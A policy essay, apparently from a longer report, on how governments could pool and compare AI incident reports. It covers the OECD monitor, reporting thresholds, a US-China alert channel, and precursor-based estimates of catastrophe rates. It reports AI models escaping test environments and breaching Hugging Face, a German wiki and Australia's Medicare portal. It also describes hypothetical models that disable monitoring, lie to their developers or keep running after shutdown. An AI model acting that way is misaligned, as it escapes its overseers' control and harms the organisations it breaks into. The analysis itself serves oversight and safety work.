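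The governments could also disagree about how many forms to submit. In the OECD's monitor, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) covers Hugging Face and four other platforms in one entry. *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) combines the Hugging Face attack with the takeover of a German programming site. One government might file a single form for all of this and another might file six. Sidhu and colleagues list when an AI incident begins and ends as an open problem. The form has no field for the number of events in a report, so a reader adding up the forms would not notice the difference.

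### One event, ten entries

The OECD planned to test its form by letting people submit reports to its monitor, now called the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. In early December 2026, 21 months after the form came out, the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* still described open submission as "currently being developed". For now, the monitor uses only news articles, which it labels with some of the form's fields, such as country, industry and affected stakeholders.

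The OECD's own monitor is therefore the clearest user of the format so far. Individual governments may use the fields in their own systems, but Sidhu and colleagues found in July 2026 that there were still no standardised requirements for monitoring and reporting. They proposed another template. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) had already proposed one, with added fields for causes, severity and separate types of harm. The AI Incident Database hosts several classification systems, including CSET's, because its founders assumed that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. According to Sidhu and colleagues, nobody has applied any of these systems to the whole database.

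The monitor is almost entirely automated. A news platform groups articles that seem to be about the same event. OpenAI language models then classify each group, and each article in it, as an incident, a hazard or neither. If most of the articles receive a different label from the group's, the group takes that label. Another model uses three of the articles to write the summary and fill in the fields. The OECD does not independently verify the result, and it warns readers not to treat entries as its official views.

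Between 21 July and 6 September 2026, the OECD's monitor produced at least ten separate entries about the Hugging Face intrusion. Eight classify it as an incident and two as a hazard. One hazard entry, *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), mentions breaches at several companies in its summary but explains the label by stating that no direct harm has occurred yet. The other, *OpenAI's Codex Persistent Mode Causes Security Incident at Hugging Face* (2026), links the event to a different OpenAI product. The earliest entry, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), gives disruption of critical infrastructure as the reason for its label but lists only economic and reputational harm. *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026) dates the intrusion to 22 July, nine days after it ended.

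The duplicates are a known weakness. The monitor adds articles to an existing entry for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events. News about Hugging Face kept coming for two months, as OpenAI, regulators and outside researchers released more details. A minor incident covered for a day gets one entry, but a dramatic one can get ten entries, so the monitor overcounts the events that an analyst of catastrophic risk would care about. An analyst who counted each entry as a separate break-out would add ten to the numerator of r for this one event.

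The AI Incident Database has a single record of the intrusion, number 1604, with twelve news articles and company statements attached. People edit this database, and its editorial guide tells them to keep an incident separate from the reports about it and to check whether the event already has a record. This takes more work, which may be one reason the database is much smaller than the OECD's monitor. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports 1,460 incidents in the database, against 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor.

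Much of the gap comes from what counts as a hazard in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Its entries for 12 November 2026 include the unveiling of an Israeli cruise missile, a funding round for a German drone company, and a US Federal Reserve governor's speech warning about jobs. Each could plausibly lead to harm, so including them isn't strictly an error. But someone who wanted to know how often AI systems nearly cause disasters would have to discard most of these entries.

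### What the news leaves out

A database built from news can only contain incidents that journalists hear about. The earliest of the ten entries is dated 21 July, the day OpenAI said publicly that its models were responsible and five days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. If both companies had kept quiet, there would probably have been no entries. The OECD's *AI Incidents* acknowledges that incidents reported in the media are likely only a small subset of the total.

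Other industries know much more about how many incidents they miss. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites an estimate that American aviation authorities learn of 91 percent of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Most of those reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute, and some add details to collisions already on file. An analyst can correct for the gaps in a record known to be 91 percent complete, but not for those in a "small subset" of unknown size.

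*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* argues that underreporting is so widespread that even a database that counts some incidents twice probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm. This is plausible for deepfake fraud, where thousands of victims never appear in the news, but it is a much less safe assumption for rare and spectacular events. If there were four serious break-outs in a year and the press covered two of them, ten entries for each would make twenty, five times the true number. Analysts also can't check the monitor against the AI Incident Database with much confidence, because the two probably rely on many of the same news sources.

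Trends are also hard to read. The OECD's *AI Incidents* page describes an exponential increase in incidents, whereas the monitor's front page reports that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Both can be true because news about AI has grown so much. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* uses shares of coverage, sorted into 14 themes such as cyberattacks and child safety. This is a sensible way to study press attention, but the number of AI articles is a poor substitute for exposure to AI, because coverage can grow without any increase in use.

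### How closely coders agree

Better collection wouldn't help much if two people with the same facts filled in the form differently. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on this. It covers 1,331 reported incidents involving children, 1,143 of them from the OECD's monitor. Two team members classified the incidents independently, then settled their disagreements by discussion. The researchers measured how well the two had agreed before the discussion on a random sample of 150 incidents.

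They used two standard measures, Krippendorff's alpha and Cohen's kappa. Both equal 1 if the coders always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. By convention, an alpha above 0.80 supports firm conclusions, and one between 0.67 and 0.80 supports only tentative ones.

| What the coders judged | Agreement | Closest field on the OECD form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Category of harm | alpha 0.73 | Harm type |
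| How the system or its users failed | alpha 0.67 | Relation to the incident |
| Whether to flag a plausible worst case | kappa 0.58 | Severity (hazard or incident) |

Suppose each coder flags half the cases. They would then agree on 50 percent of cases by chance. A kappa of 0.58 means their agreement is 58 percent of the way from chance to full agreement, so they would agree on 0.50 + 0.58 × 0.50 = 79 percent of cases and disagree on about one in five. The coders were flagging reports that didn't make clear whether harm had fully occurred, which is close to the judgement that separates a hazard from an incident.

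Jiao and colleagues found the least agreement where the distinction between categories is open to dispute, such as between improper and malicious use. In 112 of the 1,331 cases, or 8.4 percent, the public reports didn't contain enough information to categorize the harm to the individual child. The OECD form requires a harm type, so anyone recording those cases on it would have had to choose one anyway.

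An earlier, much smaller test supports the same conclusion. For *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three of the researchers classified five AI security incidents, and their agreement ranged from 0.65 to 0.78. They disagreed most about harm, a subject in which two of them had much less background than the third. Agreement between ChatGPT and the human coders was only about 0.55. Newer models may do considerably better, but the OECD's description of its monitor still lists GPT-4o, a 2024 model, for the final choice between incident and hazard.

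Neither study used the OECD's form, and five incidents are too few for a firm conclusion. Still, governments would probably agree less than these coders, who belonged to one team, worked from one set of instructions and had nothing to gain from a particular answer. Training can reduce disagreement, but *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) found that better definitions and examples did not remove it, partly because annotators bring their own cultural and personal experience. Some databases let annotators look up how others labelled similar incidents, as *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (2022) recommends when reports lack technical detail. This makes the labels more consistent, but an early mistake can then spread to later records.

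The OECD form makes the wrong fields mandatory for comparing countries. Three of its seven mandatory fields require judgements on which even trained colleagues disagree, while the country, the system and the developer, which people can usually check, are optional. A group of governments could fix this without renegotiating the form. They could require any company reporting on its own system to give those facts and the date, and treat severity and harm type as provisional labels that another government may revise.

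## Deciding which incidents must be reported

Even with a perfect form, governments will get comparable numbers only if they collect it for the same events. The *reporting threshold* is the rule that decides which events must be reported, and changing it can change the totals even when the events themselves stay the same. Until April 2012, British employers had to report any workplace injury that kept a worker off normal duties for more than three days. The government then raised this to more than seven days. Anyone who compared the totals before and after without knowing about the new rule would have thought that British workplaces had suddenly become safer.

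If two countries have different reporting thresholds, the one with the lower threshold can drop its minor cases to match the other's data. The country with the higher threshold can't add minor cases to its data, because it never collected those reports. A comparable international record can therefore include only events that every participating state makes reportable. Very few AI incidents currently meet that condition.

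Governments also need to decide what a report is for. A routine report goes to an authority that counts and studies incidents. It can take weeks, but it should be complete, and the threshold should be low enough to catch near misses. An urgent alert goes to another government while it can still act, for example by disconnecting a network or calling off retaliation for what was really an accident. It has to be fast and can be incomplete, or even wrong. A state might want thousands of routine reports a year and only a handful of alerts. Using one threshold for both would produce either too many alerts or too few routine reports.

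Routine reports can serve two conflicting purposes. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* distinguishes between learning from past incidents and holding companies responsible for them, and finds that few systems in other industries do both. A company that expects a fine has a reason to interpret the reporting threshold narrowly. American aviation addresses this partly through at least eight separate voluntary channels for pilots, technicians, air traffic controllers and other staff.

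### Three laws with little in common

As of July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to the same paper. California followed with a law, SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. The table compares SB 53's reporting threshold with those of the EU's AI Act and China's cybersecurity incident rules, which took effect in November 2025.

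| | EU: "serious incident" | California: "critical safety incident" | China: cybersecurity incident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What someone must report | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Tampering with or theft of a model's weights, or loss of control, that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | Any incident graded "relatively major" or worse, such as a leak of a million people's personal data or a direct loss of 5 million yuan (roughly $700,000) |
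| Who must report it | The AI system's or model's provider | The developer of a frontier model | The operator of the affected network |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure; "without undue delay" for the most powerful general-purpose models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 to 4 hours, depending on the operator |
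| Who receives it | National regulators, or the EU's AI Office for general-purpose models | California's Office of Emergency Services | Cyberspace, police or sector authorities |

The EU's reporting deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The EU has postponed the main duties for those systems until December 2027 at the earliest, so the deadlines have little practical effect for now. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report incidents "without undue delay". It has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets the same three deadlines for these models and adds a 5-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and cases in which a model copies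 its own weights to an outside system.

Of the three thresholds, California's comes closest to capturing the incidents that people worried about catastrophe want to know about. Only California's covers a model deceiving its developer when nobody has been harmed, although it excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it. But the law requires death or injury before a loss of control becomes reportable, so the freight company's runaway agent wouldn't qualify under either reading of "loss of control". The law defines "catastrophic risk" more narrowly still, as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

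The Chinese threshold is the easiest to apply, since officials can count leaked records and lost yuan. But a network operator has to report a large data leak whether a criminal, a faulty update or an AI agent caused it, so an analyst would have to pick out the AI cases afterwards. A 2023 Chinese regulation on generative AI also makes companies report illegal content to the government, but it applies much more to models' output than to agents' actions.

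Suppose an AI agent shuts down the computers of a large hospital for seven hours. Staff postpone operations, but nobody is hurt and the hospital restores everything from backups. Under the Chinese rules, the hospital would probably have to report this within hours. The EU definition is unlikely to cover it as a disruption of infrastructure, because it was reversible, though a lawyer could argue that the cost amounts to serious harm to property. In California, the developer would have nothing to report. Now suppose a model disables its developer's monitoring during ordinary work and lies about it, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. California's law would cover this, but the Chinese rules and the EU definition would not unless further harm followed.

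If the three authorities pooled their reports, the events reportable under all three laws would mostly be disasters that people would notice without a database. The pooled total would also mix events from very different populations, because one authority receives reports from developers and another from the owners of affected networks.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

No law obliges the United States and China to warn each other about AI incidents. Officials have tried to fill this gap for several years. Four people who attended talks in Switzerland in 2024 told the Los Angeles Times that American delegates had hoped for an emergency channel, but their Chinese counterparts treated runaway AI as an almost theoretical problem and turned to export controls. The idea came up again in May 2026, after both governments were alarmed by the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to break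 into computer systems.

On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to be national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he presented this as a channel for communication, not a treaty. The US kept chip export controls out of the talks. After Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week, each government announced a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which each devote one sentence to the channel.

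The two governments had apparently agreed to have a channel before agreeing on how to use it. A week after the summit, Bessent said he still planned to propose a notification process and thought Beijing would accept it, as Brown (2026) reported in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*. On 10 November he said the countries had agreed to establish a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. The Straits Times reports that he also expected them to exchange methods for testing models before release. China's public summary did not include that work, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

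The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November publicly added little to the channel. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for more communication and coordination against AI safety risks, but it doesn't mention incidents or alerts. When Bessent told CNBC the next day what the trip had achieved, he talked about human involvement in military decisions. Trump's "joint guardrails" could include rules for the channel, but he didn't say so. The leaders planned to meet again in Miami in December. Early that month, The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) still described that meeting as upcoming.

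### Trigger, staff and reply

The channel has no published trigger for reporting. Bessent's phrase "national security event" lets each government decide what threatens its security, so a government embarrassed by an incident can easily decide that the incident doesn't qualify. Specialists have suggested more concrete triggers. Paul Triolo told VOA that a likely one is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger would cover an agent that quietly explored a power company's network and left without damaging anything, but Chan's would not. A warning arguably matters most in such a case, because the power company's government might otherwise think a foreign army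 was preparing an attack.

Bessent described the channel as a way for either government to report serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes. That is awkward for open models, which anybody can download and run. If a criminal in Brazil uses a Chinese open model to attack an American bank, Beijing may not know about it. Bessent also cited an incident in which Kimi, a Chinese model, sent sensitive Chinese data to the American company Anthropic, whose staff were the first people outside China able to notice the problem. If each government had to report only incidents involving its own models, the government best placed to give a warning would have no duty to do so in cases like these.

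The governments also haven't said who would answer. Triolo thinks the channel would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutions or at new regulators. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, says an incident that affects the control of nuclear weapons should quickly reach both leaders. At present the main negotiators are Bessent, a finance minister, and Vice Premier He Lifeng, as Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* notes. The two countries' armed forces have a separate working group on crisis communications, which met on 2 and 3 November. If an agent entered a naval supplier's computers unintentionally, either channel could be the right one, and in an emergency officials might lose hours working out which to use.

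The least developed part is what happens after an alert. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that an intrusion by AI agents was not a deliberate attack. An attacker would also claim that the intrusion was an accident, so a believable alert would need details that the other side could check, such as the times of the intrusion, the addresses the agent used and the commands that would stop it. Those details could reveal how a company's most valuable system works, or how a government monitors its networks. Triolo expects the channel's durability to depend on how well the two sides protect such information.

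All of this depends on the domestic reporting systems that Triolo says both governments need first, because a government can promise quick alerts only about incidents that companies must report quickly. China's cybersecurity rules require network operators to report incidents to the government within hours, but don't necessarily require the same of the developer whose agent caused the problem. The United States has the leading developers but no comparable federal reporting duty. Bessent said in October that even the government's reviews of new models were voluntary. Developers in California must report critical safety incidents to a state emergency office, which may forward the reports to the federal government but has no deadline for doing so.

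### The Medicare portal

A real intrusion into a third country shows why these details matter. On 18 June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which publishes statistics about the country's public health insurance. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed records tied to individual patients. The company learned of the intrusion in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened.

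The table shows how each threshold applies to those facts. The Chinese rules don't apply in Australia, so their row shows the result if the portal had belonged to a Chinese agency.

| Threshold | Would the intrusion qualify? | Deadline | Who would have heard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Probably not, as there was no serious harm | Without undue delay | EU AI Office |
| EU code of practice | Arguably, as a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | EU AI Office |
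| California's SB 53 | Probably not, as nobody was hurt | 15 days | California's emergency office |
| Chinese cybersecurity rules | Probably not, as there was no large leak, loss or outage | 1 to 4 hours | Chinese authorities |
| Triolo's suggested trigger | Yes | None suggested | The other government |
| Chan's suggested trigger | No | None suggested | Nobody |

California's clause on deception could require a report, but only if the model had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Nothing in EconoTimes' short account suggests this.

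The EU's code comes closest to requiring an earlier notice. If the breach counted as serious, OpenAI would have had five days to report it. OpenAI learned of the intrusion in August, so that deadline would have fallen on 5 September at the latest, before it told Australia. A 15-day deadline would have required an earlier notice only if OpenAI had learned of the intrusion before 26 August. But under the code OpenAI would have reported to the EU, and neither the code nor any of the three laws would have required it to tell the Australian government.

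Every deadline for developers starts when they become aware of the incident. OpenAI learned of this one in August, 44 to 74 days after it happened depending on the exact date, so even the strictest deadline could have saved only 10 to 40 days. A country that wanted to know in June would have had to detect the intruder itself or require developers to check their agents' activity logs soon after each test. That requirement concerns monitoring rather than reporting, but without it a notice can meet a 24-hour deadline and still arrive two months after the incident.

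### Four questions for an epidemic

Governments have run a shared alert rule in public health since 2007. After China had been slow to report the SARS outbreak of 2002 and 2003, the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) revised the International Health Regulations, which now bind 196 countries. Annex 2 of the regulations is a flowchart that tells a national official when to notify the WHO. A single case of smallpox, polio caused by a wild virus, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza always requires notice. For other events the official answers four questions:

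1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international restrictions on travel or trade?

If the answer to at least two is yes, the country must notify the WHO within 24 hours of making its assessment. The official doesn't need to estimate the probability of a pandemic. The WHO's director-general decides later, with advice from experts, whether the event is an international emergency, so notifying isn't an admission of a crisis. If the WHO hears about an outbreak from somebody else, it can ask the country to verify the report and expect a first reply within 24 hours.

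An AI version of this rule would have covered the Medicare intrusion. An agent entering a foreign government's system during a test was certainly unusual, and it had already crossed a border, which makes two yeses even though the impact wasn't serious. A third is possible, since Australia might have restricted OpenAI's products. The rule works for near misses because an event can qualify by being unusual and able to cross borders. Designers would have to keep reviewing what counts as unusual, though. If agents broke into foreign websites every week, the break-ins would no longer be unusual, and the rule would begin to miss them just as they became more dangerous.

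The annex still relies on unstated judgments of probability. An official has to decide when a risk of spread is "significant", much as an official using the OECD's hazard definition has to decide what "plausibly" means. In *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*, Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues (2011) tested whether officials make the same decisions about the same events. In 2009 they sent descriptions of ten fictitious events to the offices responsible for notification in 193 countries, and 74 percent of the offices replied. A panel of experts assessed the events separately.

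For the five events that the panel considered notifiable, a median of 82 percent of officials agreed with the panel. For the other five, the median was only 51 percent, so about half the officials would have notified the WHO of events that the panel thought didn't need it. The instrument was therefore *sensitive* (it caught most of the true cases) but not very *specific* (it also caught many others). Haustein and colleagues recommended clearer definitions and more guidance on how to use the questions.

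This kind of error is preferable in an urgent alert, since an unnecessary phone call does little harm. It is a serious problem for statistics, however, because differences between countries' totals may reflect only their officials' reporting habits.

Disagreement of this size would also strain a channel between only two countries. Suppose 80 percent of officials would report a given event and two governments decide independently. The chance that one would report it and the other would not is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32 percent. With an event that splits officials 55 to 45, they would differ about half the time. A government that later discovered such a difference would probably suspect concealment, even if both had applied the same four questions in good faith.

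The study probably overstates in one respect how well the annex works, because notifying the WHO of an imaginary outbreak has no consequences. A real notification can lead other countries to close their borders to travellers or ban the reporting country's exports. The fourth question treats the risk of such restrictions as a reason to report, but officials who fear them most also have the most reason to stay silent. If a government answered similar questions honestly about an AI incident, the company involved could lose foreign customers in the same way.

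### Seven levels for a nuclear accident

Some governments may want to attach a severity level to each alert, so that the recipient knows at once how worried to be. Nuclear regulators use the International Nuclear Event Scale (INES), which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced in 1990, four years after Chernobyl, mainly to help authorities explain events to the public. It runs from level 1, an anomaly, to level 7, a major accident. Levels 1 to 3 are classed as incidents and levels 4 to 7 as accidents, and each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below.

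The scale considers harm to people and the environment, damage inside the plant, and how far an event weakened the plant's layers of safety. Under the last criterion, a near miss can receive a level even when no radiation escapes. The OECD's list of AI severities has no equivalent. However, the country where the event happens chooses the level, and the IAEA does not overrule it.

The Fukushima disaster was a severe test of the scale. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the nuclear plant in Japan, and its reactors began to overheat. The ratings then changed as follows.

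| Date in 2011 | Who gave the rating | Level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 March | Japan's nuclear regulator | 4, for reactor 1 |
| 15 March | France's nuclear regulator | 6 |
| 18 March | Japan's nuclear regulator | 5, for each of reactors 1, 2 and 3 |
| 12 April | Japan's nuclear regulator | 7, for the whole plant |

On 18 March, the official Japanese rating was lower than the one the French had given three days earlier. Each step stands for a factor of about ten, so the first and last Japanese ratings differ by a factor of about 1,000. The accident did get worse after 12 March, but much of the radiation had already escaped by the time Japan chose level 5. Japan raised the rating in April mostly because its agencies had worked out how much radioactive material had been released. It also switched from rating reactors separately to rating the whole plant, so a count of accidents at level 5 or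 above would have been three in March and one in April.

Levels have an advantage over exact numbers because people can agree on the level while disagreeing about the measurement. In April, one Japanese agency estimated the release from Fukushima at 370,000 terabecquerels (a unit of radioactivity) and another at 630,000. Both figures were far above the minimum for level 7, so the difference didn't affect the rating. But levels also hide large differences at the top of the scale. Chernobyl released roughly ten times as much as Fukushima and is also rated level 7, the highest level.

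A rating that took a month to settle would be little use in an urgent alert between governments, and a mild first rating could do harm if the recipient relied on it. Japan ordered people near the plant to evacuate on the evening of 11 March, before the first rating in the table. A first alert about an AI agent could also leave out the rating and give only what the sender knows, such as which systems the agent has entered, whether it is still running and whom to call. Officials could add a rating in the routine report weeks later, mark it as provisional and keep the earlier ratings on file when they change it.

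## Deriving a probability from incident records

Even if governments agreed on terms, forms and thresholds and shared a complete record of AI incidents, they would still have to derive a probability of catastrophe from it. Dividing the number of catastrophes by exposure gives zero, because nobody has recorded a catastrophe. That estimate must be too low, just as a new driver who gets through a year without a crash still has some chance of crashing.

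If an event hasn't happened in n units of exposure, statisticians can use a shortcut called the *rule of three*, which puts the 95 percent upper bound on the event's rate at about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. The rule works because, at a steady rate λ, the chance of seeing no events in n units is exp(−λn), which is about 5 percent when λn = 3 and smaller if the rate is higher.

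Suppose a year passes with 10,000 system-years of AI activity and no catastrophe. The upper bound is 3/10,000 = 0.0003 per system-year, or three catastrophes a year at that level of activity. This is correct but almost useless to a government. If activity stayed the same, it would take 1,500 years without a catastrophe to bring the bound down to one every 500 years.

A best estimate is at least as hard to get as a bound. Bayesian statisticians start from a *prior*, a distribution representing what they believed before seeing the data, and some priors are meant to represent ignorance. After that one year without a catastrophe, two standard priors of this kind give average rates of 1 and 0.5 catastrophes a year. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such priors can give conflicting advice and recommends using all the information available. For AI, much of that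 information comes from near misses.

### From near misses to a rate

A *precursor* is an event that would have become a catastrophe if further barriers had failed. Precursor analysis uses these events to estimate the rate of a catastrophe that is too rare to count. It has four steps:

1. Analysts go through the incident reports and select the precursors.
2. For each one, they work out which barriers still stood between the event and a catastrophe.
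3. They estimate the probability that all those barriers would have failed too. This is the event's conditional probability of catastrophe.
4. They add up these probabilities and divide the sum by the exposure during which the events happened.

If ten agents break out in 1,000 system-years, and each break-out has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in catastrophe, the chances add up to 0.01. Dividing by 1,000 system-years gives a rate of 0.00001 catastrophes per system-year, which is an estimate of r × b in the formula λ = E × r × b.

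A broken safeguard can be a precursor even if it is never needed while it is broken. Suppose a power plant's backup generator is out of order for 30 days, and the plant loses outside power once every ten years on average. The chance of losing outside power during those 30 days is about 0.008. If the remaining backups would fail 1 time in 100, the conditional probability of an accident is about 0.00008. An AI developer could do the same calculation for a week in which its monitoring software was switched off.

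### How the nuclear regulator does it

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) runs the best-known programme of this kind, the Accident Sequence Precursor programme. A review group recommended in 1978 that the NRC analyse precursors as they occurred, and the programme started in the summer of 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor's core partly melted.

The programme estimates the rate of severe core damage, which is less serious than a public catastrophe. At Three Mile Island the core was badly damaged, but the containment building kept most of the radioactive material inside. Core damage is easier to define than a disaster and closer to the events that occur at plants. Governments could choose a similar intermediate event for AI, such as an agent that keeps running for 24 hours after its operator tries to stop it, and leave for later the question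 of how likely that event is to lead to catastrophe.

The first report, *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Minarick and Kukielka, 1982), covered 1969 to 1979. Analysts screened about 19,400 event reports from American plants, examined 529 in detail and selected 169 precursors. They classed 52 of these as significant because the conditional probability of severe core damage was at least 1 in 1,000.

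To estimate the probabilities, the analysts used *event trees*. An event tree starts from an initiating event and branches according to whether each safety system works or fails. Most of the precursors fitted one of four standard initiating events, such as the loss of outside power or of the water supply that carries heat away from the reactor. The analysts took the failure probabilities largely from the same event reports. If staff could probably have repaired a failed system in time, they counted the failure at half or a tenth of its weight. Some estimates rested on very little data, such as the failure probability for the backup water supply, which came from only eight events.

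The NRC now uses a much lower threshold, counting a degraded safety system as a precursor if it raised the probability of core damage by at least 1 in a million. For initiating events, the threshold varies between plants but is never below 1 in a million. The NRC's list of recent precursors includes the 2024 failure of a backup diesel generator at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania. A "significant" precursor still needs a probability of at least 1 in 1,000, and these have become rare. In an annual report that looked back on a decade with 138 precursors, the NRC dated the last significant one to 2002.

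### What the nuclear industry disputed

Minarick and Kukielka estimated between 1.7 and 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years. At that rate, 100 reactors would have one case every two to six years. The industry's safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), reviewed the work within months and concluded that the estimate was 30 times too high.

*Interim Research Information Letter 136* (Minogue, 1983), a memo by the NRC's research director, compares the two sides' figures event by event. Three events dominated the total: the Three Mile Island accident, a 1975 fire among the control cables of the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, and a 1978 incident at Rancho Seco in California, where a dropped light bulb caused a short circuit and operators lost many of their instruments.

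| | NRC's contractors | INPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three Mile Island | 1 | 0.27 |
| Browns Ferry fire | 0.39 | 0.0036 |
| Rancho Seco | 0.25 | 0.00036 |
| Cases of core damage per 1,000 reactor-years, all events | 4.5 | 0.76 |

INPO and the contractors disagreed by a factor of about 100 on Browns Ferry and about 700 on Rancho Seco. They had the same reports and agreed on what had broken. INPO gave operators more credit for improvising when equipment failed, and it counted backup systems that the contractors had left out, including some that plants installed only after 1979. It also thought the contractors had overestimated how often certain safety systems fail, by a factor of five for the backup water supply.

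Core damage happened at Three Mile Island, so its probability should be 1. INPO reached 0.27 by dividing by about 1,500 reactor-years, which included other countries and ran into 1982, whereas the contractors had divided by 432 American reactor-years. This would have been reasonable if INPO had also looked for precursors in the extra reactor-years, but it added none. A government could easily make the same mistake with AI if it counted the whole world's system-years but only its own incidents.

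Minogue rejected the factor of 30. He thought INPO had probably left out Three Mile Island and compared the sums of the remaining probabilities. When he recalculated the overall rates, he found that they differed by a factor of about six. The contractors lowered their own range slightly after the reviews, to between 1.3 and 3.5 per 1,000 reactor-years.

Some of the disagreement came from errors that better information could fix. The owner of the small La Crosse plant in Wisconsin complained that the analysts had misunderstood how its cooling systems fitted together. The analysts agreed, and the probability for one event there fell from 0.018 to 0.00012, a factor of 150. But an advisory committee told the NRC that large differences were likely to remain even if both groups used the same detailed event trees, because the analysis depended so much on judgement. Rival governments would probably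 find it harder to agree than these engineers, who worked in one country under one regulator and studied plants whose designs were on file.

Minogue considered the core damage rate the programme's least reliable result, because the later steps of an accident were extrapolated rather than observed. He thought the analysis was most useful for picking out the most dangerous events from thousands of reports. The list of 52 significant precursors held up reasonably well under review, although the probabilities did not. Governments might similarly agree on which five AI incidents of the past year came closest to catastrophe, even if they disagreed about how close each one came.

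### Forty incidents and two states

The same thing can happen with AI. In an invented example, two states record the same 40 incidents over 2,000 system-years. They assess 39 of them the same way and disagree about one, in which an agent broke out of its test environment.

| Incidents | State A: probability for each | State A: sum | State B: probability for each | State B: sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
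| 30 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 |
| 9 | 0.0001 | 0.0009 | 0.0001 | 0.0009 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Total | | 0.0112 | | 0.0013 |
| Catastrophes per million system-years | | 5.6 | | 0.65 |

State A's rate is almost nine times State B's, and the break-out accounts for 89 percent of State A's rate. With 10,000 system-years of activity a year, State A expects a catastrophe about every 18 years and State B about every 154 years. Both rates are well within the rule of three's upper bound, which is 1,500 per million system-years after 2,000 system-years without a catastrophe.

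Both states could defend their figures. Suppose that three barriers remained after the break-out. Monitoring software misses an escaped agent 1 time in 10, the operator's attempt to stop it fails 1 time in 10, and the companies that run the outside networks fail to stop it 1 time in 100. State B treats these failures as independent and multiplies them to get 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001. State A points out that the operator learns of a break-out only from the monitoring software, so the operator will certainly fail to stop an agent that the software misses. State A also thinks that the network companies would miss an agent able to evade the software 1 time in 10. It therefore calculates 0.1 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

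More data on each barrier wouldn't necessarily settle this, because the states disagree about how the barriers depend on each other, and testing each barrier on its own doesn't show that. Using a cautious bound for each barrier doesn't help much either. If two barriers have each stopped all of 300 attacks, the rule of three gives a 95 percent upper bound of 1 percent on each barrier's failure rate, and multiplying the bounds gives 1 in 10,000. But both barriers are unlikely to be as bad as their bounds allow, so the product is more pessimistic than a 95 percent bound should be. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns about this compounding. If the barriers fail together, though, the product may still be too low.

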